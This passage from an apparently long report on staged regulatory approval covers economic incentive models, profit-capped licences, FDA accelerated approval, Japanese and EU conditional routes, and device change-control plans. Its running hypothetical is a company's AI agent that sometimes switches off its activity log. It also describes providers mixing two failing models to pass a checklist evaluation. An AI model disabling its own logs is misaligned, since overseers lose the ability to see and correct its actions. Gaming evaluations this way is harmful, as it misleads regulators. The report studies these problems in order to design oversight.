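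Now suppose that the expected harm is 2.5. If nobody finds out the true figure, the efficient decision is a ban. The firm might investigate in the hope of showing that the harm is only 1.2 and saving its product. The regulator investigates too little because it ignores profits and so undervalues discovering that a product is tolerable. Lawmakers can correct this by letting the regulator take the whole profit as a fine for consumers whenever someone proves that the harm is tolerable. But the same fine applies if the firm supplies the proof, so the firm would earn nothing from the product it saved.

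Lawmakers can restore the firm's motive to investigate only by making the regulator less efficient. They can let the regulator ban products without proof, keep fines below the firm's profit and restrict the regulator's budget for investigations. The firm then investigates to avoid a likely ban. The purest form of this approach is approval before release, under which Figueroa and colleagues find that firms investigate even more than is ideal.

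The remedy isn't always worthwhile. In the numerical examples, which use the same values of 1 and 1, the firm should ideally spend 40% of its resources on investigation when the expected harm is 1.49. Under the best achievable rules, however, it spends nothing, because persuading it to investigate would distort the regulator's decisions too much. At an expected harm of 1.65, persuading it is worthwhile, and the firm spends 38%. If the expected harm is below 1, which is the benefit to consumers alone, no combination of these powers makes the firm investigate.

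Competition can further weaken a firm's motive to investigate. In one example, a firm without rivals spends 47.5% of its resources on investigation. When two firms compete for the whole market, each spends nothing on investigation if the firm that invests more in its product is very likely to win. If luck plays a large part in who wins, each spends about 31%, and the chance that at least one discovers the harm is slightly higher than with a single firm.

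These results depend on the firm being unable to change its product much after finding a problem. The server company might be able to fix whatever made its agent switch off the log, and the model leaves out this reason to investigate. Figueroa and colleagues assume that every finding becomes public, and leave concealment to later research. Their regulator has no authority before release, so it can't refuse a product that lacks a required test.

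### Letting profit grow with the evidence

Bates and colleagues propose contracts in which a firm pays for a trial and gets a licence that caps its profit, with a higher cap for a stronger result. The regulator sets the caps so that the maker of an ineffective product can't expect to earn more than the trial cost. This extends the break-even rule for a single test to results of any strength.

Suppose a trial costs $10 million. An ineffective product gets a strong result 1% of the time, a moderate one 9% of the time and a weak one 90% of the time. The regulator could allow a profit of up to $640 million after a strong result, $40 million after a moderate one and nothing after a weak one. The maker of an ineffective product could expect at most $10 million ($6.4 million plus $3.6 million), which is what it paid for the trial. If an effective product gets a strong result 60% of the time and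 a moderate one 30% of the time, its maker could expect up to $396 million.

Dividing each limit by the cost of the trial gives 64, 4 and 0. Statisticians call such a score an e-value, and it averages no more than 1 when the product is ineffective. The regulator can use these scores without knowing how many applicants are bluffing or how large the market is.

According to Bates and colleagues, a firm that faces only one trial and can choose any permissible contract would pick an all-or-nothing one, which amounts to an ordinary test with a pass mark. Gradual rewards become more useful when evidence arrives over several rounds. The firm can then take some of its permitted profit early or stake it on the next trial, and betting everything on the first round is no longer its best choice.

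Bates and colleagues also calculate the risk of giving early permission on weak evidence. Their example is a drug that would earn $10 billion if approved, with trials costing $50 million in total. Under a standard requiring two successful trials, a company that submitted a placebo would lose $44 million on average. If success in either of two trials were enough, it would gain $444 million on average. The calculation leaves out lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation and any other checks by the regulator. It also assumes that the company gets the full profit, whereas a good system of conditional approval would end sales when a later study failed.

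#### Payment at milestones

Chugg and colleagues extend these contracts to trials in which the firm watches the results come in and decides when to stop. The regulator can reward the firm at the end or along the way. A reward at the end can shrink if later evidence is bad, but the regulator can't take back rewards already given, so it has to promise less when it gives them along the way.

Suppose it costs $10 million to enter the trial. However long the trial runs, an ineffective product has at most a one-in-ten chance of reaching a score of 10 and at most a one-in-a-hundred chance of reaching 100. The regulator could allow $50 million of profit when the score first reaches 10 and another $500 million when it first reaches 100. Each milestone is worth at most $5 million on average to the maker of an ineffective product, so it can't expect to get back more than its $10 million. If the regulator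 allowed profit only at the end of the trial, it could allow $1 billion for a final score of 100. Staged approval therefore lowers an honest firm's eventual profit limit by $450 million but lets it start selling earlier.

Milestones resemble staged approval, but they control only what the firm can expect to gain. They don't limit the harm that an ineffective or dangerous product does after it reaches the first milestone by luck.

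#### Licences for AI providers

Cheap tests are a problem here too, because a score of 100 on a $20,000 evaluation would permit a profit of only $2 million. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* replaces the cost of the trial with a market entry fee, which a regulator could set high enough to allow larger profits. Providers would then choose a licence that pays according to their model's test results, and non-compliant providers would expect to lose money.

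The paper proves that such a scheme can deter every non-compliant provider and keep every compliant one only under certain conditions. The main condition is that any mixture of failing models must also fail, and many rules that seem sensible do not meet it.

Suppose a rule requires a score of at least 75% on each of two tasks. One model scores 95% and 65%, and another scores 65% and 95%, so both fail. But a provider that sends each query to one of them at random scores 80% on both tasks and passes, without improving either model. If the regulator bans all such mixtures, it must also reject a single model that scores 80% on both tasks, because the results may look the same.

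Any checklist that requires a provider to pass every item can have this problem. The paper suggests replacing it with a single measure, such as a weighted average. But with an average, good performance on one task can make up for poor performance on another. That may be acceptable for accuracy, but it is harder to accept when an AI agent is very good at maintenance and occasionally disables its log.

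In one experiment, the licences separated good models from bad ones. The models had to tell land birds from water birds in photographs, and 95% of the water birds in the training data appeared against water. A model that relied on the background failed to earn back its entry fee of 15, while one trained to do well on every combination of bird and background reached the maximum licence value of 250.

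#### Revealing doubts by choosing a test

A firm's choice of contract can reveal what it believes. In *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025) analyze menus of contracts, each combining a test, an entry cost and a reward.

Suppose a firm can choose from a menu of two tests, and passing either one earns it 100. The easier test costs 27, and an effective product passes it 80% of the time and an ineffective one 5%. The harder test costs 12, with pass rates of 56% and 1%. A firm that thinks its product has an 80% chance of being effective expects to make 38 after the fee on the easier test and 33 on the harder one. A firm that puts the chance at 30% expects to make 0.5 and 5.5. The confident firm therefore pays more for the easier test, and the doubtful firm reveals its doubt by choosing the harder one.

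If the regulator can set the costs, the rewards and the pass marks, it can get this information at almost no extra expense. But it learns only that the firm has doubts. If the server company chose the harder test, no one would learn about the activity log from that choice.

All of these contracts also depend on the regulator seeing every trial, including any the company ran privately. To get the company to hand over bad results, the regulator has to make disclosing them worth more to the company than hiding them.

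### Disclosing or concealing: a worked example

The figures in this example are invented. The server company has found that its agent sometimes switches off the log, and it must decide whether to tell the regulator. Full release is worth 100 to the company, 40 from a limited first stage and 60 from wider sales later.

If the company conceals the finding, the regulator discovers it before the second stage with probability q. The company then keeps the 40 it has earned, doesn't earn the remaining 60 and pays a fine of 50, so it ends up with −10. If the regulator doesn't discover it, the company earns the full 100. On average, concealing pays 100 × (1 − q) − 10 × q, or 100 − 110q.

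What the company gets for disclosing depends on how the regulator responds. Disclosing is better for the company than concealing when the chance of discovery is above the figure in the last column.

| Regulator's response to disclosure | Value of disclosing | Chance of discovery needed for honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the product | 0 | 0.91 |
| Allows the first stage but blocks all expansion | 40 | 0.55 |
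| Allows the first stage, with a one-in-ten chance of expansion | 46 | 0.49 |
| Allows the first stage, with an even chance of expansion | 70 | 0.27 |

The rows differ only in how the regulator treats an honest company. The fine and the regulator's ability to detect concealment stay the same. A regulator could also raise the fine from 50 to 200, and a company facing refusal would then be honest if the chance of discovery were above about 0.38 and it could afford the fine.

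The incentive to disclose also depends on the second decision. Suppose the company could get full permission at the start, and the regulator could only fine it 50 after discovering the concealment. Concealing would then earn the company 100 − 50q. Even if discovery were certain, the company would make 50, but it would make nothing if it disclosed and was refused permission.

The company also has to believe the regulator's promise of leniency. Once it has admitted the problem, officials may be tempted to block expansion whatever they said before. Ottaviani and Wickelgren explain that such a promise is hard to enforce because outsiders can see whether a regulator reversed a decision but can't easily tell what standard it applied. If the company thinks its chance of expansion is one in ten, the regulator needs to be almost twice as likely to discover concealment as it would if the company thought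 the odds were even.

Most importantly, the example leaves out harm to the public during the first stage. Suppose the fault would cause harm of 20 in the first stage and 80 in the second, and the regulator allows expansion only if the company has fixed the fault. The table below compares refusal with the most generous response.

| Chance of discovery | Expected harm if disclosure brings refusal | Expected harm if disclosure brings a first stage and an even chance of expansion |
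|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 68 (the company conceals) | 20 (the company discloses) |
| 0.95 | 0 (the company discloses) | 20 (the company discloses) |

Approving an agent despite a fault its company has reported protects the public when the regulator is bad at discovering concealed faults, but exposes customers to a risk that refusal would have prevented when the regulator is good at it. Some companies would report the fault anyway, out of principle or fear of scandal, and approval would let their risky products onto the market without making them any more honest. If the first stage of deployment alone could cause a catastrophe, the regulator would have to learn of the fault before anyone used the agent, because stopping at the second stage would be too late.

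The example also treats the chance of discovery as fixed, although a company could lower it by keeping fewer records or telling fewer employees. It leaves out rivals, who might take the second-stage customers while an honest company fixes its product. And it assumes that a company that discloses pays no fine, which the law would have to guarantee.

The company in the example has already found the fault. If it had never run the fifty tests, it could have expected the full 100, 30 more than it gets by reporting the fault under the most generous response. So even a staged licence that rewards companies for reporting faults would need to require tests before each stage.

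## Drugs approved early with studies still owed

Since 1992, the FDA has let companies sell some drugs before proving that they help patients, on condition that they supply the proof later. Europe and Japan have since created similar programs. The records of these programs show how often companies finish the studies they owe once their drugs are on sale, and what regulators do when the results are disappointing.

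Under standard approval, a company must prove that a drug works before selling it. The U.S. Code bars companies from selling a new drug across state lines until the FDA has approved an application for it. The trials supporting an application usually measure something patients care about, such as how long they live or how well they can walk. The FDA also accepts a substitute measure if research has shown that it reliably predicts such outcomes. For example, a drug that lowers LDL cholesterol can get standard approval because lower LDL predicts fewer heart attacks and strokes.

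### Three early routes

The American route, accelerated approval, began as a response to the HIV/AIDS crisis. It covers serious conditions and has a weaker entry requirement. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) explains that the company needs to show an effect only on a surrogate endpoint, an early sign, such as tumour shrinkage, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company then owes a confirmatory study by a date agreed with the FDA. If the study succeeds, the drug gets regular approval. Accelerated approval has no expiry date, but the FDA can withdraw the drug if the study fails or the company doesn't pursue it diligently.

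The European Union has granted conditional marketing authorisations since 2006. The company must show that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks on the evidence so far, that the drug meets an unmet medical need, and that patients gain more from having it now than they risk from the missing data. The company must also be likely to supply the missing data later. The authorisation lasts one year, and the company has to apply for each renewal and report on the studies it owes. When it has completed them, it can get a standard authorisation.

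Japan's route covers regenerative medicine, which includes products made from living cells and some gene therapies. These products vary from one batch or patient to the next, which makes large trials difficult. According to the PMDA, Japan's drug review agency, the health ministry can approve such a product if it is predicted to work and its side effects are not expected to make it worthless. This approval lasts up to seven years, though the ministry can extend it. Before it expires, the company must apply again with evidence that the product works.

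| Route | Evidence at entry | What the company owes | Deadline | How early permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US accelerated approval | An effect on a surrogate endpoint | A confirmatory study | A date for each study, but none for the approval | Regular approval, or withdrawal by the FDA or the company |
| EU conditional authorisation | Benefits that outweigh risks on incomplete data | Studies listed in the authorisation | A date for each study, plus yearly renewal | Standard authorisation, non-renewal or revocation |
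| Japanese conditional, time-limited approval | A prediction that the product works, with tolerable side effects | Evidence of efficacy from use or trials after sale | Up to seven years, with a possible extension | Full approval, refusal or expiry |

If nobody does anything, an American drug stays on sale, while a European or Japanese one eventually loses its permission.

A drug that has failed to qualify for standard approval can also be approved through an early route. In November 2020, an FDA advisory committee voted against standard approval for Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen. In June 2021, the agency gave it accelerated approval instead, because it cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain. Three committee members resigned. Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that critics asked how the FDA could rely on a predicted benefit when it already had trial results measuring the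 actual benefit and had found them inadequate.

### Whether companies finish the studies

Companies often finish these trials late. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) followed 177 trials that companies owed for approvals between 2012 and mid-2021. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, 54% missed their due date. Among trials outside cancer, 93% were late. Manufacturers had reported a delay before the due date in only 8% of the late trials. A federal inspector general's report in 2022 found that, of 104 drugs with unfinished trials, a smaller share (35) had fallen behind their original schedule.

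Most accelerated approvals for cancer drugs are eventually converted to regular approval or withdrawn. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, counted 166 such approvals between 1992 and 2022, treating each approved use of a drug separately. By August 2024, 102 had become regular approvals, 30 had been withdrawn and 34 were still unresolved. The median time was 3.1 years to regular approval and 3.8 years to withdrawal.

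A company that expects its drug to fail a confirmatory trial has a financial reason to delay the trial. Suppose the drug earns $200 million a year and the company thinks the trial has a 60% chance of failing. Finishing a year sooner would cost the company $120 million in expected sales, not counting any extra revenue from regular approval or any FDA penalty for delay.

Some delays have more innocent causes. Once patients can get a drug from their doctor, fewer will join a trial that might give them a placebo. Small companies may also be unable to pay for the trial until they have early approval. Stealth BioTherapeutics makes a drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic disorder with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States. It planned to fund its confirmatory trials by selling a voucher for faster FDA review, and it would get the voucher only if the drug was approved.

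A long delay may be a sign that a drug has limited benefit. Ariadna Tibau and colleagues found that, among drugs that eventually got regular approval, the median wait was 2.3 years for those with a high clinical benefit and 3.9 years for the rest. In Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be 'cautionary sign'* (2025), Tibau said that prolonged waits should count as "early warning signs of limited clinical benefit." A long wait doesn't necessarily mean that the company is stalling, because a very effective drug produces a clear result sooner than a less effective one.

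Starting the confirmatory trial early also seems to help. Regular approval took a median of 2.8 years when the trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval, and 5.6 years when it was not. Part of this gap exists because the earlier trials had a head start. Companies may also start early on the drugs they trust most, so requiring every company to start early might save less time than the comparison suggests.

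### Whether the drugs helped patients

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, looked at 46 accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2017, all with at least five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or better for 20 approvals (43%) and had not shown this for 19. The other seven had no results yet. The FDA had nevertheless converted 63% of the 46 to regular approval, so it converted at least nine without a demonstrated benefit of this kind.

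The FDA often accepts another surrogate endpoint as confirmation when it converts an early approval to a regular one. A drug might get early approval because it shrinks tumours, then regular approval because it delays their growth. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, followed 90 cancer approvals from 2012 to 2020. Of the 51 that the FDA converted, only 25 had evidence of longer survival. A company can therefore meet its obligation in full without establishing whether its drug helps patients live longer.

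A drug may extend survival even when its trial shows no survival benefit. Many cancer trials let patients in the control group switch to the new drug when their disease gets worse. If the drug works, it helps these patients too, which narrows the difference between the groups.

Defenders of accelerated approval count years of life instead of drugs. Johnson & Johnson's *Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in oncology* summarizes a study which estimated that early access to 69 cancer treatments gained American patients about 263,000 years of life between 2006 and 2022. In a commentary in the managed-care journal AJMC, the National Pharmaceutical Council, an industry-backed research group, gives a range of 148,000 to 368,000 years for about 911,000 patients, depending on the assumptions used. BioCentury's *Quantifying impact of accelerated approval on life extension*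 (2024) called the main figure "almost certainly an underestimate" and described some of the critics' research as misleading.

Naci and colleagues, who are much more critical of the programme, also found large gains. They estimated that early access gave 178,708 patients on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, about 76,000 extra years of life, or roughly five months per patient. The defenders' estimate works out at about three and a half months per patient, although the two studies cover different patients and periods.

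The gains were uneven. Three of the 90 approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, produced 68% of the extra years. More than half the patients took drugs with no proven survival benefit, and 17% took drugs for uses that companies later withdrew. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, including $2.9 billion for the withdrawn uses. The average cost of about $263,000 per year of life gained is well above the $100,000 to $150,000 that US analysts often treat as good value.

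Both sides can therefore be right. Most of the drugs in Liu and colleagues' sample had not been shown to help patients live longer or better, but a few excellent drugs can justify an early route that also lets in many disappointing ones. The case for early approval is much stronger for people with a fatal disease and few alternatives than for people who could safely wait, and it depends on the regulator removing the disappointing drugs reasonably soon.

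### Makena and the difficulty of withdrawal

Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011 based on a small study. A larger trial, reported in 2019, found no benefit. According to The Hospitalist, the FDA proposed withdrawal in 2020, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022. The agency withdrew Makena and eight generic versions on April 6, 2023, according to its official notice (2023).

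Fortune (2023) called Makena's removal the first time the FDA had formally forced a drug off the market after approving it on promising early data. The FDA had revoked the cancer drug Avastin's approval for breast cancer in 2011, but Avastin stayed on sale for other cancers. In other earlier cases, companies withdrew their drugs once the agency made its intentions clear. Makena's side effects included blood clots and depression, and FDA staff saw no advantage in keeping a drug with those risks and no confirmed benefit.

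The manufacturer ran the study it owed, and the FDA, doctors and the public all knew the trial had failed. The drug still stayed on sale for two and a half years after the FDA proposed removing it. In the previous section's models of withdrawal, a regulator acts once the evidence is bad enough, but here the company could keep selling the drug while it contested the proposal.

In 2009, the GAO, Congress's auditor, recommended that the FDA specify in advance when it would use its power to withdraw these drugs quickly. The FDA disagreed that this was necessary.

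### What changed in 2022

Before 2022, the FDA had little leverage even at approval. Its regulations said that confirmatory studies should be underway by then. But RAPS reported that Jacqueline Corrigan-Curay, a senior FDA official, told a conference that if a drug met the other criteria and its study had not begun, "we couldn't say no." The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *New Draft Guidance From FDA Explains When an Accelerated Approval Trial Is "Underway"*, notes that some companies had enrolled no patients in their confirmatory studies more than a year after approval.

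In December 2022, Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The revised law, the U.S. Code's *Expedited Approval of Drugs For Serious Or Life-Threatening Diseases Or Conditions*, lets the FDA require that a study be underway before it approves a drug. The agency must set the study's conditions by the date of approval, and these can include enrolment targets and a completion date. It can also withdraw approval through a faster procedure if the study fails or the company doesn't pursue it diligently. Companies now have to report progress every 180 days instead of once a year, and the agency must publish information about it. If the agency decides that no study is needed, it must publish its reasons.

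Companies appear to have responded quickly on the first point. Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect?* found that 10 of the 11 new drugs and biological products given accelerated approval in 2023 had confirmatory studies underway or complete. The exception was a vaccine for a tropical disease.

Contested withdrawals may have become faster too, but only one has gone through the new procedure. Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, left the market seven months after the FDA proposed its removal. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that under the old rules, Avastin's withdrawal took 11 months and Makena's took 30.

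Uncontested withdrawals have also become more common. The FDA withdrew six cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021 and has withdrawn 25 since, mostly by asking companies to give them up. The increase isn't all due to the new law, because the agency had already started reviewing overdue cancer approvals in 2021.

It is harder to tell whether decisions have become faster. One analysis cited by Kaltenboeck and colleagues found that the average time to withdrawal for cancer drugs fell from 9.5 years for 1992–2013 to 3.2 years for 2014–2024. If those periods refer to when the drugs were approved, some of the fall only reflects shorter follow-up, because a drug approved in 2020 can't yet have spent nine years on the market. The same analysis found that conversion to regular approval also became faster. But in Liu and colleagues' data, as reported in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*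 (2024), the time to conversion rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years.

#### When a trial fails and the drug stays

The 2022 law lets the FDA act faster but doesn't require it to, and several recent cases show how much discretion it still has. Ocaliva, a liver drug, received accelerated approval in 2016. In 2024, its confirmatory trials failed to show fewer deaths or transplants, although a comparison with untreated patients outside the trials looked better. The FDA refused regular approval but left the drug on sale while it considered more data. In 2025, the FDA identified further safety concerns and asked the manufacturer to withdraw Ocaliva, and the manufacturer did.

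In the confirmatory trial of Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, treated children improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale and untreated children by 1.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. The FDA still granted regular approval for children who could walk, after families argued that improvements on other measures mattered to them, and extended accelerated approval to those who could not. After several patients died of acute liver failure, the agency demanded a halt to shipments, then allowed treatment again for those who could walk.

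Sarepta, which makes Elevidys, has other drugs on the market under accelerated approval. The first, Exondys 51, reached the market in 2016 after raising levels of a muscle protein to less than 1% of normal. Key FDA staff had thought that patients would probably need at least 10% to benefit. Kaltenboeck and colleagues say that Sarepta missed the deadline for confirmatory data on Exondys 51 but still sells it. In November 2025, the company published trials of two similar drugs, which showed no significant difference from placebo in patients' ability to climb stairs. It still plans to seek regular approval for both drugs.

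If a regulator is sometimes lenient about failed trials, companies have less reason to fear finishing a trial, but also less reason to be sure of a drug before applying. Sarepta's record suggests that leniency doesn't necessarily produce evidence quickly.

IntuitionLabs, a software vendor that tracks these approvals, says that the cancer drug Tazverik lost two approved uses in June 2026 after a safety problem emerged in its confirmatory trial. In such a case, the required study served its purpose. But according to Clinical Leader (2026), the FDA had still not published final guidance on the reformed programme by May 2026.

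Companies may also avoid the obligation altogether. If a drug gets regular approval based on a surrogate endpoint, the accelerated approval law does not require a confirmatory study, however uncertain the drug's benefit. RAPS describes an analysis of 385 cancer drug approvals from 2006 to 2025 whose authors were concerned that the FDA was using accelerated approval too little.

### Permission that runs out

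Japan's time limit requires the company to act if it wants to keep its product on the market, which reverses the burden that kept Makena on sale. Of the first four products to enter the market this way (HeartSheet, Stemirac, Collategene and Delytact), two came off it in 2024.

Collategene, a gene therapy for blocked blood vessels in the legs, came closest to a lapse by default. It got conditional approval in 2019, and its maker, AnGes, applied for full approval in 2023. AnGes then withdrew the application and planned to submit a new one, according to Citeline's *AnGes To Withdraw, Refile HGF Gene Therapy In Japan*. The PMDA now lists the authorisation as expired, and the regulator didn't have to prove that Collategene was ineffective or win a hearing.

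HeartSheet, a patch of muscle cells for severe heart failure, left the market after being refused full approval. Terumo had received conditional approval in 2015 and applied for full approval in September 2023. In July 2024, a government committee concluded that the product should not get it, according to the health ministry's *Report on the Deliberation Results*. The trade publication Pharma Japan, in *HeartSheet's Conditional Approval to Be Withdrawn as Early as August* (2024), reported that the ministry would then end the conditional approval. Terumo had struggled to find enough patients for its study, so the time limit could not guarantee good evidence. It did force a decision, but nearly nine years after HeartSheet entered the market.

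In October 2026, a Japanese government panel backed full approval for Stemirac, a cell treatment for spinal cord injury that Nipro had sold under conditional approval since 2018. Akinai (2026), in the news outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun, reported that the company had retested whether the treatment worked, using data collected after it went on sale, and that the health minister called it the first product to reach full approval this way. Japan also used conditional approval in 2026 for the first two products made from iPS cells, which are ordinary adult cells reprogrammed into stem cells, with trials planned after the products go on sale.

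European regulators can also let permission lapse at yearly renewal, but this helps only if they are willing to refuse, and they have been slow to do so. The European Medicines Agency counted 30 conditional authorisations in its review of the first ten years. Eleven had become standard, companies had withdrawn two for commercial reasons, and the regulators had revoked none. Translarna, another Duchenne drug, received its authorisation in 2014 and kept it through repeated renewals, even though later trials failed to confirm its benefit. The European Commission declined to renew it in March 2025.

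Those who pay for drugs can also make it less profitable for companies to delay the studies they owe. According to headlines in Pharma Japan, in November 2025 a government pricing council backed halving the profit allowance in the prices of conditionally approved regenerative products. New pricing rules followed in January 2026, starting with Elevidys. In the United States, Medicare restricted coverage of Aduhelm and similar drugs by asking for further clinical evidence. Both measures resemble the contracts described earlier, in which permitted profit grows with the evidence, but neither uses a formula tied to trial results.

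### What companies tell the regulator and what they tell the public

When the FDA refuses an application, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing the problems. For years it kept these letters confidential, so the public usually had only the company's account. In Lurie and colleagues' *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015), FDA staff broke 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 into 687 statements and checked whether the companies' press releases contained each one.

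RAPS reported that the press releases matched 93 of the statements, or 14%. The share was only slightly higher for the most important topics, at 16% for efficacy and 15% for safety. Companies issued no press release for 18% of the letters, and BioCentury's *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (2015) reports that 21% of the releases contained nothing that matched the letter. Peter Lurie told The Rheumatologist that the press releases left out most findings linking a drug to higher mortality.

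Companies left most of the serious complaints out of their press releases. The need to keep a release short doesn't explain this, though it could explain leaving out some complaints about labels or factory records.

The study does not address whether the companies had been honest with the FDA. The agency could list the problems because it had the companies' applications and trial data. If anything, the comparison shows that companies reveal much more when a regulator requires evidence and can refuse approval than when they decide what to announce. The people left uninformed were investors, doctors, patients and rival companies that might be about to repeat the same mistake.

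Regulators can close this gap by publishing their own reasons for rejecting drugs. A company that expects them to do so has much less to gain from a selective press release. The European Medicines Agency already had to publish its reasons in 2015, according to Clinical Research News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015). The FDA followed in July 2025, when it published more than 200 rejection letters for drugs it had since approved. In September, it added 89 letters about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn, and said it would release future letters promptly.

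Since 2007, a separate US law has required sponsors to post the results of many drug trials on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of finishing. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials with results due and reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of them, and on time or late for 64%. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. The law allows daily fines, but the researchers found no sign that the government had imposed any.

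Failures to report information to the regulator are much harder to count, because the agency has no record of what it wasn't told. In 2019, for example, the FDA announced that some of the animal data in the application for Zolgensma, a gene therapy made by the Novartis subsidiary AveXis, had been manipulated. AveXis knew this before the therapy was approved but told the agency only afterward. The FDA left Zolgensma on the market because the results in human patients still supported it.

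## Medical device software: changes approved in advance and reports after sale

Unlike a pill, a program that reads chest scans can change after it is approved. Nine months later it may have changed six times, although the regulator examined only the first version. To deal with this, the FDA has tried approving some future changes in advance and approving the company more than the product. Both approaches depend on evidence from use, most of which comes from manufacturers. Utah has started allowing AI systems, in stages, to prescribe medicines.

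### Clearance by similarity

In the United States, the riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials. Most moderate-risk devices take an easier route called 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. A low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate can use the De Novo route, and it can then serve as a predicate for later devices.

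Nearly all AI medical devices have come through 510(k), according to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025). This route relies on comparison with an older product and doesn't require manufacturers to test a device on new patients before sale. The comparison may work well enough for a syringe, but two programs that look for tumours can have the same purpose and average accuracy and still miss tumours in different patients. Devices can also become less similar to the original over several generations, because each one only has to resemble the device it cites.

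After the FDA clears a device, the manufacturer generally needs a new submission for any significant change, as the law firm McDermott Will & Emery explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*. The manufacturer makes the first judgment about whether a change is significant. If it decides the change is minor, it keeps its reasoning on file, and the FDA may never read it. A manufacturer can therefore avoid a new submission by calling a change minor or by putting off fixing a flaw, which gives it a reason to do either.

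### A change control plan, step by step

The December 2022 law that strengthened accelerated approval also created a way around this problem. A company can now submit its device with a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes the company may make without a new application. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers all three routes to market (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

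A 2019 FDA discussion paper used the example of software that watches the heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen levels of intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Suppose the version under review detects 91% of real crises and gives 20 false alarms per 100 patient-days. (These figures, and the rest of the plan below, are invented.)

The plan starts with the **planned changes**. The company says it will retrain the software on new recordings to reduce false alarms. The software will still be for adults in intensive care and will still sound the alarm when instability begins. A promise to "improve the algorithm" would be too vague for the FDA to assess.

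The **test protocol** then sets out where new data will come from, how the company will retrain and test the software, and how it will release updates and tell users. In this case, the company will test each new version on 200 recorded crises from hospitals that supplied no training data. The new version must detect at least 182 and give fewer false alarms than the current version.

In the **impact assessment**, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. Fewer false alarms might lead nurses to respond faster to real ones. But a retrained version could do better on average while missing more crises in patients with darker skin, for whom oxygen sensors are often less accurate. The company therefore agrees to check results for each group and to keep the old version ready so it can switch back if necessary.

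Once the FDA has authorised the device and the plan together, the company can use the plan to decide what to do with each new version.

| New version | Test result | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained to reduce false alarms | Detects 184 of 200 crises, with 12 false alarms per 100 patient-days | Release it without a new application |
| Retrained again | Detects 178 of 200 crises, with 8 false alarms | Keep it off the market, because it failed the protocol |
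| Predicts crises 15 minutes ahead | Any result | Apply again, because the software now makes a new claim |
| Monitors children | Any result | Apply again, because the plan covers only adults |

The plan gives a company less reason to hide a flaw that it can fix by retraining, since it no longer has to wait months to release the fix. But the FDA doesn't normally see the results before each release. A retrained version that really detects only 88% of crises would have about an 11% chance of passing the test by luck. If the company trained five equally poor versions and tested each on fresh recordings, the chance that at least one passed would be about 45%. A good protocol would require the company to record every attempt and would limit how often it could try again.

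Under the 2022 law, the FDA can require a company to commit in its plan to notifying the agency if the device does not work as intended under the plan. The law also provides that when another manufacturer cites the device as a predicate, the FDA compares the new device with the version originally authorised, so that changes the agency never examined don't become the standard for later products.

The server company could use a similar plan for updates that make its agent faster at tasks it already performs. A plan would help much less with the agent switching off the activity log. The company doesn't know why the agent did this, so it can't yet say what change would fix the problem or what test would show that the fix had worked.

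### Approving the company

In 2017, the FDA began a more ambitious experiment, the Software Precertification Pilot Program, or Pre-Cert, with nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Samsung. The FDA would assess how well each company developed software and monitored it after release, looking at patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and what it called a "proactive culture". A company that did well could then release its lowest-risk software without product review and its riskier software after a shorter review. In return, the company would share data on how its products performed in use.

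The FDA ended the pilot in 2022 after concluding that the approach was not practical under existing law. Congress had told the agency to judge devices, and a well-run company's product still had to meet the ordinary legal requirements. The agency said a new approach of this kind would need legislation. In 2018, Elizabeth Warren and two other senators had already questioned whether the FDA had the authority to run the programme. The pilot also had only nine volunteer companies, too few to show whether good companies reliably make safe software.

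Certifying a company could make it more or less likely to report faults in its products. Suppose certification saves a company $5 million on each of 20 products. If it might lose the certificate for reporting a fault in one product, reporting puts $100 million in savings at risk. If it can lose the certificate only for concealing faults, concealment puts those savings at risk instead. To encourage reporting, a regulator would have to revoke certificates for concealing faults but not for reporting them, and companies would have to believe that it would.

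### Reports from manufacturers

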